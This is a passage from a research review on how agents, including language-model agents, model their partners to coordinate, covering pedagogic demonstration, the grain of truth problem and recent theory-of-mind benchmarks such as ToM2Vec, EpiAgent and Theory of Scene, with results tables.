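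Ho and colleagues give a formula for a target that is showing a task instead of just doing it:

P(path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α,

where P(R | path) is the probability that an observer would assign to the reward function R after seeing the path, and α sets how strongly the target favours informative paths. In two experiments, people who taught by demonstration behaved broadly as this model predicts. For example, they chose paths whose length made the goal clearer.

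Suppose the observer thinks the target at the fork is equally likely to prefer the berry or be indifferent. After one ordinary move right, the observer should be 59% sure of the preference. With α = 5, a target that wants to show it prefers the berry goes right 93% of the time. An indifferent one goes left 91% of the time, because that is the clearest way to show that it doesn't prefer the berry. An observer that knows the move is meant to inform can therefore be 91% sure of the preference after one move right.

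If it is wrong about the target's intention, however, it will be badly overconfident. The table gives the observer's average loss in nats after one move, where lower is better and ignoring the move would give 0.69:

| | Target is just acting | Target is showing |
|---|---|---|
| Observer assumes the target is just acting | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Observer assumes the target is showing | 1.03 | 0.27 |

The literal reading is less accurate in its best case but much safer. At the fork, it has the lower average loss if the target is showing less than about 60% of the time. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), a robot that assumed the human was teaching did better with a simulated teacher than one that took the human's actions literally, but worse with real people. The paper suggests that people who are trying to teach sometimes just do the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*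 (2018) says that teaching a robot optimally may be harder for people than performing the task well, because they also have to think about how the robot learns.

Roboticists call an action legible if it makes the agent's goal easy to infer. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents in a maze that have to press the same button, red or blue, when only the leader knows which. The leader can reach either button in three moves through a central corridor, but the two routes differ only in the last move. Going round the edge takes five moves, and the first one shows which button the leader is heading for. The leader takes the longer route to help its partner. An observer that expected every agent to take its own shortest route might wrongly infer that the corridor was closed to the leader.

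### When each agent models the other

Albrecht and colleagues guarantee accurate predictions only if the observer's library of policies contains the target's actual policy. If the target is also learning about the observer, its policy depends on its beliefs, which in turn depend on the observer's policy and library. The grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993, is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set another agent is using.

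Suppose the observer wins if both agents go the same way at the fork, and the target wins if they go different ways. They can't both predict the other's move with certainty, because the observer would follow the target while the target avoided the observer, and at least one prediction would be wrong. Both can be right only if each goes left or right with equal probability. Several later impossibility results show that a solution is hard to find for large sets of strategies. The problem has a trivial solution, in which both players are certain from the start that they are playing a particular equilibrium and so have nothing to learn.

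Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. It can answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. The resulting set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. Bayesian players who hold such beliefs and repeatedly play a known game end up close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing strategy.

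Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for players who don't know the game but repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. An earlier version of the work, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), focused on unknown games, and Wyeth and colleagues think it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

A program can get arbitrarily close to the oracle's answers, but it can never determine how close it is. The players also have to use the same oracle, which amounts to agreeing beforehand on how to settle their predictions of each other. Agents built separately by different people may have no such agreement.

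In the game of Chicken, two agents can crash because one is wrong about what the other believes. Suppose the partner may have a device that locks its steering, and the observer can't see whether the partner has used it. The partner will lock its steering only if it expects the observer to swerve, and the observer will swerve only if it thinks the probability of a lock is above 2/3. If the partner thinks the observer puts this probability at 0.8, but the observer puts it at 0.5, the partner will lock its steering, the observer will go straight and they will crash. If both had used 0.8, the observer would have swerved, and if both had used 0.5, the partner would not have locked its steering.

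The agents, or the people who build them, could therefore agree on a common prior before the agents meet. They could agree on a formula that calculates the probability of a lock from evidence both agents have seen. Asking each agent for its own probability would not work well, because the observer would gain by understating it.

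## Whether explicit models of others help language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and writes its next action. Its designer can also have it first write down what the other agent wants and will probably do next. Agents built on the same language model start with something close to a common prior, because they learned from the same text and tend to react to a situation in the same way.

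Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents benefit from explicitly modelling each other. Some hold that agents coordinate better when they infer each other's goals and next actions, just as Row does better with a good estimate of what Column will choose. Others hold that these inferences add little and can do harm. They argue that two copies of one model will make the same prediction about each other, react in the same way and collide, so each should work out from the shared task who does what.

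### Answering questions and adapting to a partner

The Sally-Anne test asks a question about somebody's mind, and most tests of theory of mind in language models do the same. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this measures the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. A person who can predict somebody's next move will normally use the prediction, but a language model may not. They measure adaptation by the regret per round,

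(1/T) Σ (rₜ\* − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and rₜ\* is what the best response to the other agent would have earned.

In their simplest test, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would have a regret of about 1:

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
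|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent almost perfectly but still played about as well as chance, because it didn't use its model of the opponent's policy to choose its own move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap. A model of a partner helps cooperation only by changing what the observer does, so a test that measures only prediction can't show whether the model helps.

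The models in the table date from 2023, and the gap seems to have narrowed since. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test, in which the model has to say what Sally believes. They told the model what she should believe and let it move people and objects between rooms until she believed it. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models (3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) on 600 tasks, and had the models answer questions about matching stories.

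When the goal involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer. If it answered correctly 80% of the time, it would succeed by acting only about a third of the time. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It succeeded in roughly 80% of the acting tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings than theirs did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since. The test covers only beliefs, and its characters watch events but never act on their own, so success shows that a model can plan with beliefs but not that it can adapt to a partner.

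### Agents that infer what a partner wants or will do

Hypothetical Minds (Cross et al., 2024) models the other agents' policies. It prompts a language model to propose hypotheses about their strategies, test these against the agents' behaviour, and use them to choose an action. This resembles type-based reasoning, but the language model writes the library of types during the game. AutoToM models goals and beliefs by automating Bayesian inverse planning, but the comparison with ROTE tested only how well it predicts, not whether it helps an agent adapt.

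Adaptive theory of mind (Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses past interactions to estimate how many levels deep a partner reasons, because an error of one level can reverse the prediction of what the partner will do.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, argue that words are a poor medium for such models, because a sentence tends to commit the agent to a single guess. After three moves right, "the target prefers the berry" leaves out the 24% chance that it is indifferent. Their method uses ten vectors, or lists of numbers, from inside the neural network, which could represent several possibilities at once. The training works as follows:

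1. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, play together, and one of them writes out its reasoning.
2. The method records the network's internal state at ten points in this reasoning, which gives ten vectors.
3. The other copy, which sees only its own side of the game, tries to produce the same ten vectors, and training makes its attempts more similar to the originals.

During play, the agent produces ten vectors from what it can see and includes them in its input when it reasons and acts. Training never rewards the agent for doing well in the game. The vectors combine the partner's goals, beliefs and plans, so the method doesn't model any of them separately.

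The table gives average scores in three Overcooked kitchens, with 30 games in each:

| What the agent does before acting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasons as usual | 94.7 |
| Answers a prompt about its partner's goals and next actions | 96.4 |
| Describes its partner's reasoning in words, after training to do so | 97.6 |
| Takes a vote among three lines of its own reasoning | 98.7 |
| Uses adaptive theory of mind | 98.9 |
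| Uses ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Reads its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Perfect information about the partner adds 23 points, and ToM2Vec achieves about half of that gain. The methods that express the partner's thoughts in words add much less. Voting, which doesn't model the partner, does about as well as the best of them, so their small gains may come from extra reasoning alone.

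ToM2Vec also beat the untrained model in four other settings, though some of its leads over other methods were small. In negotiations among six parties, it reached a deal in 71 of 100 games, compared with 62 for the untrained model and 68 for a model prompted to think about the other parties. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that ToM2Vec did significantly better than every alternative, but its lead of three deals over the prompted model could easily be due to chance.

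The gain in Overcooked also appeared with partners the agent had not trained with. It was 17.3 points with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and about 8 with Gemma 4. The trained agent also answered questions about its partner more accurately. It identified the partner's current subtask 62.3% of the time and its next action 64.0% of the time, compared with 53.0% and 55.3% for the untrained model and 16.7% for guessing.

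*EpiAgent* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent uses its model of the other. In its two games, bargaining and simplified poker, each player has a secret persona that encourages a particular style of play. The agent, a trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, guesses its opponent's persona and then chooses an action based on the guess. Training rewards guesses more when they make the opponent's next move more probable, so the agent never needs to see the opponent's true persona. A persona is closest to a type in a library of policies.

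The experimenters then kept the trained agent fixed and replaced its guesses. Each cell gives the average reward:

| Source of the persona | Bargaining, first player | Bargaining, second player | Poker, first player | Poker, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The agent's own inference | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The truth | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

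The agent uses its guesses, since changing them changes its reward. But the first row overstates the benefit, because a wrong persona can mislead an agent that has learned to rely on one. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same kind of training but made no guesses. In games without illegal moves, *EpiAgent* reports an average of 0.092 in bargaining and 0.042 in poker for the agent that guesses, compared with 0.041 and −0.026 for the one that doesn't. Hypothetical Minds, which relies on prompting alone, did better in poker than an agent with no opponent model, but worse in bargaining. It also made illegal moves in 55% of its poker games.

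Further evidence suggests that models of others need training. *MindGames* (2026) analyses a 2025 competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, one team gave its model an extra layer for remembering events and deducing players' roles. Its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. A small trained model, Qwen3-8B, also finished ahead of a prompted GPT-5 across the other three games.

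The competition is a weak test of theory of mind. The teams modelled different things, from beliefs to hidden roles, and half of the final Secret Mafia games contained at least one rule error. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings because its opponents made mistakes. The teams also used language models available in 2025, and stronger ones exist now.

### Two copies of the same agent

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue against predicting the partner in *Theory of Scene*. In their game, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. A competitive target requires exactly one agent to choose it, while a cooperative target requires both to choose it in the same step.

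Two agents at the same level of reasoning always clash at the fork, and two copies of one model that have to take different targets are in the same position. After a collision, the copies may also revise their predictions in the same way and collide again.

Adding randomness helps only a little. If both agents choose independently and with the same probabilities among K targets, they collide with probability at least 1/K. Their chance of taking all eight competitive targets in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most

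7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27.

Randomness also makes them less likely to meet at a cooperative target. Yuan and colleagues call this double problem the symmetry trap.

They compare two prompting schemes. "Classic theory of mind" models the partner's policy, while Theory of Scene has no explicit model of the partner:

| Step | Classic theory of mind | Theory of Scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the situation | Describe the situation |
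| 2 | Compare earlier predictions with what the partner did, and correct beliefs about it | Decide whether the scene and the agents' roles already divide the work |
| 3 | Predict the partner's next action | Decide whether each target needs both agents, only one, or one after the other |
| 4 | Choose the best response | Work out a division of labour for the team, and do one's own part |

In DivvyBench, the two agents get the same prompt, except that one is called Leader and the other Follower. With Theory of Scene, both might conclude that the leader takes the first fruit on the list and the follower takes the second.

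The main tests used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for every agent. They also included Overcooked and GovSim, in which five agents harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much:

| Method | Competitive games completed | Cooperative games completed | Mixed games completed | GovSim rounds survived | Overcooked output, relative to no partner model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partner model | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 26.5% | 1.00 |
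| Classic theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 1.41 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 1.49 |
| Classic theory of mind with Theory of Scene's steps 2 and 3 added | 88.7% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 39.1% | 1.66 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 85.2% | 1.67 |
| Theory of Scene, without the others' past actions | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 1.54 |

Predicting the partner helped when the agents had to separate and hurt when they had to meet. Classic theory of mind's predictions were right about 92% of the time for cooperative targets but only about 30% for competitive ones, and seeing the partner's past moves didn't improve them. The predictions were accurate mainly where agents that think alike would have agreed anyway.

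Withholding the others' past actions caused no significant drop in Theory of Scene's results. However, the agents could still see which targets remained and whether their own last choice had succeeded. In a two-player game, that often reveals what the partner did. If a target disappears and the agent didn't take it, its partner must have. The agents therefore don't need a labelled record of their partner's behaviour, but they may still be using evidence about it.

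The Overcooked results also support partner models more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Classic theory of mind raised output by 41%, and with the two added steps it did as well as Theory of Scene. In that game, the agents benefited from reading the task carefully, and also predicting each other did not lower their output.

In GovSim, the two schemes differ in what they encourage agents to do, as well as in what they model. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a selfish reason to take its share first, even if its prediction is correct. Under Theory of Scene, each agent is told to work out a division for the whole team, which comes close to giving it a different goal. That instruction probably accounts for some of Theory of Scene's advantage.

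Theory of Scene also assumes, without stating it, that the partner will read the scene and reach the same division. This requires some way to tell the agents apart. When both agents had identical descriptions and all randomness was removed, they completed only 0.7% of the competitive games. Simply labelling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%.

### When the partner is different

Under level-k reasoning, prediction should work best when only one of the two agents relies on it. Some of Yuan and colleagues' other tests broadly fit this pattern. In competitive games, two agents without partner models succeeded 41% of the time, and two that predicted each other succeeded 73% of the time. When only one agent made predictions, the pair succeeded 97% or 74% of the time, depending on which one. This pattern may also help explain why the two views rest on such different results. In the Overcooked games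 with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, only one cook had learned to produce ToM2Vec's vectors, so the two were not copies reacting to each other in the same way.

Predicting the partner also worked better when the two agents ran on certain pairs of different models. With one agent on Gemma-4-26B and the other on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, classic theory of mind completed 84% of all DivvyBench games, up from 71% with two identical agents. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B as the second model, it completed only 66%. Theory of Scene completed at least 98% with either partner, though both agents used it.

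Theory of Scene was less efficient when paired with an agent that reasoned about the situation and then acted. The pair completed every competitive game, but 36% of its steps achieved nothing. When Hypothetical Minds replaced Theory of Scene, only 27% of steps achieved nothing, but the pair completed only 89% of its games. An agent that follows its own division of labour may go through several failed steps before a partner with a different plan adapts to it.

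Reading the scene is also harder when the agents know different things. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose they are a baker and a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If both know each other's profession, "mixture" suits them both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should pick "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, "house" is the safest choice. The prompts always tell both players who knows what, so the task tests whether each can take account of what the other doesn't know.

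The 14 models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, eight Gemma models, and small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found the expected word in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models found it in 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for random choices. When neither player knew, almost every model failed unless it was prompted to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

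Explicit reasoning about the partner helped here, but it reliably led to coordination only in the most capable models. Weaker models often wrote about what the partner knew but got it wrong, for example by assuming that the partner had the same information they did. The evidence is limited, because each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it find the expected words.

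### No test of inferred restrictions

These studies model policies, goals, beliefs or some mixture of them. None tests whether a language-model agent can infer what its partner cannot or will not do. *EpiAgent* comes close, because each player in its bargaining game has a secret bottom-line price that restricts the deals it will accept. But the experimenters measured only how often the agent identified its opponent's persona. The CHAIC tasks, in which language models helped people with physical limits, didn't isolate this ability either.

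Such a test could expose a weakness in relying only on the scene. Suppose two agents must collect both fruits, and Theory of Scene assigns the apple on the left to the leader, who cannot go left. The follower takes the berry. The apple remains, so both agents read the scene again and reach the same conclusion, that the leader should take it. An agent that modelled its partner's restrictions could notice the failed attempts and fetch the apple itself. DivvyBench would need only a small change to test this. The researchers could make some targets impossible for one agent to collect and compare three partners: one that knows the limit, one that has to infer it and one that only reads the scene.
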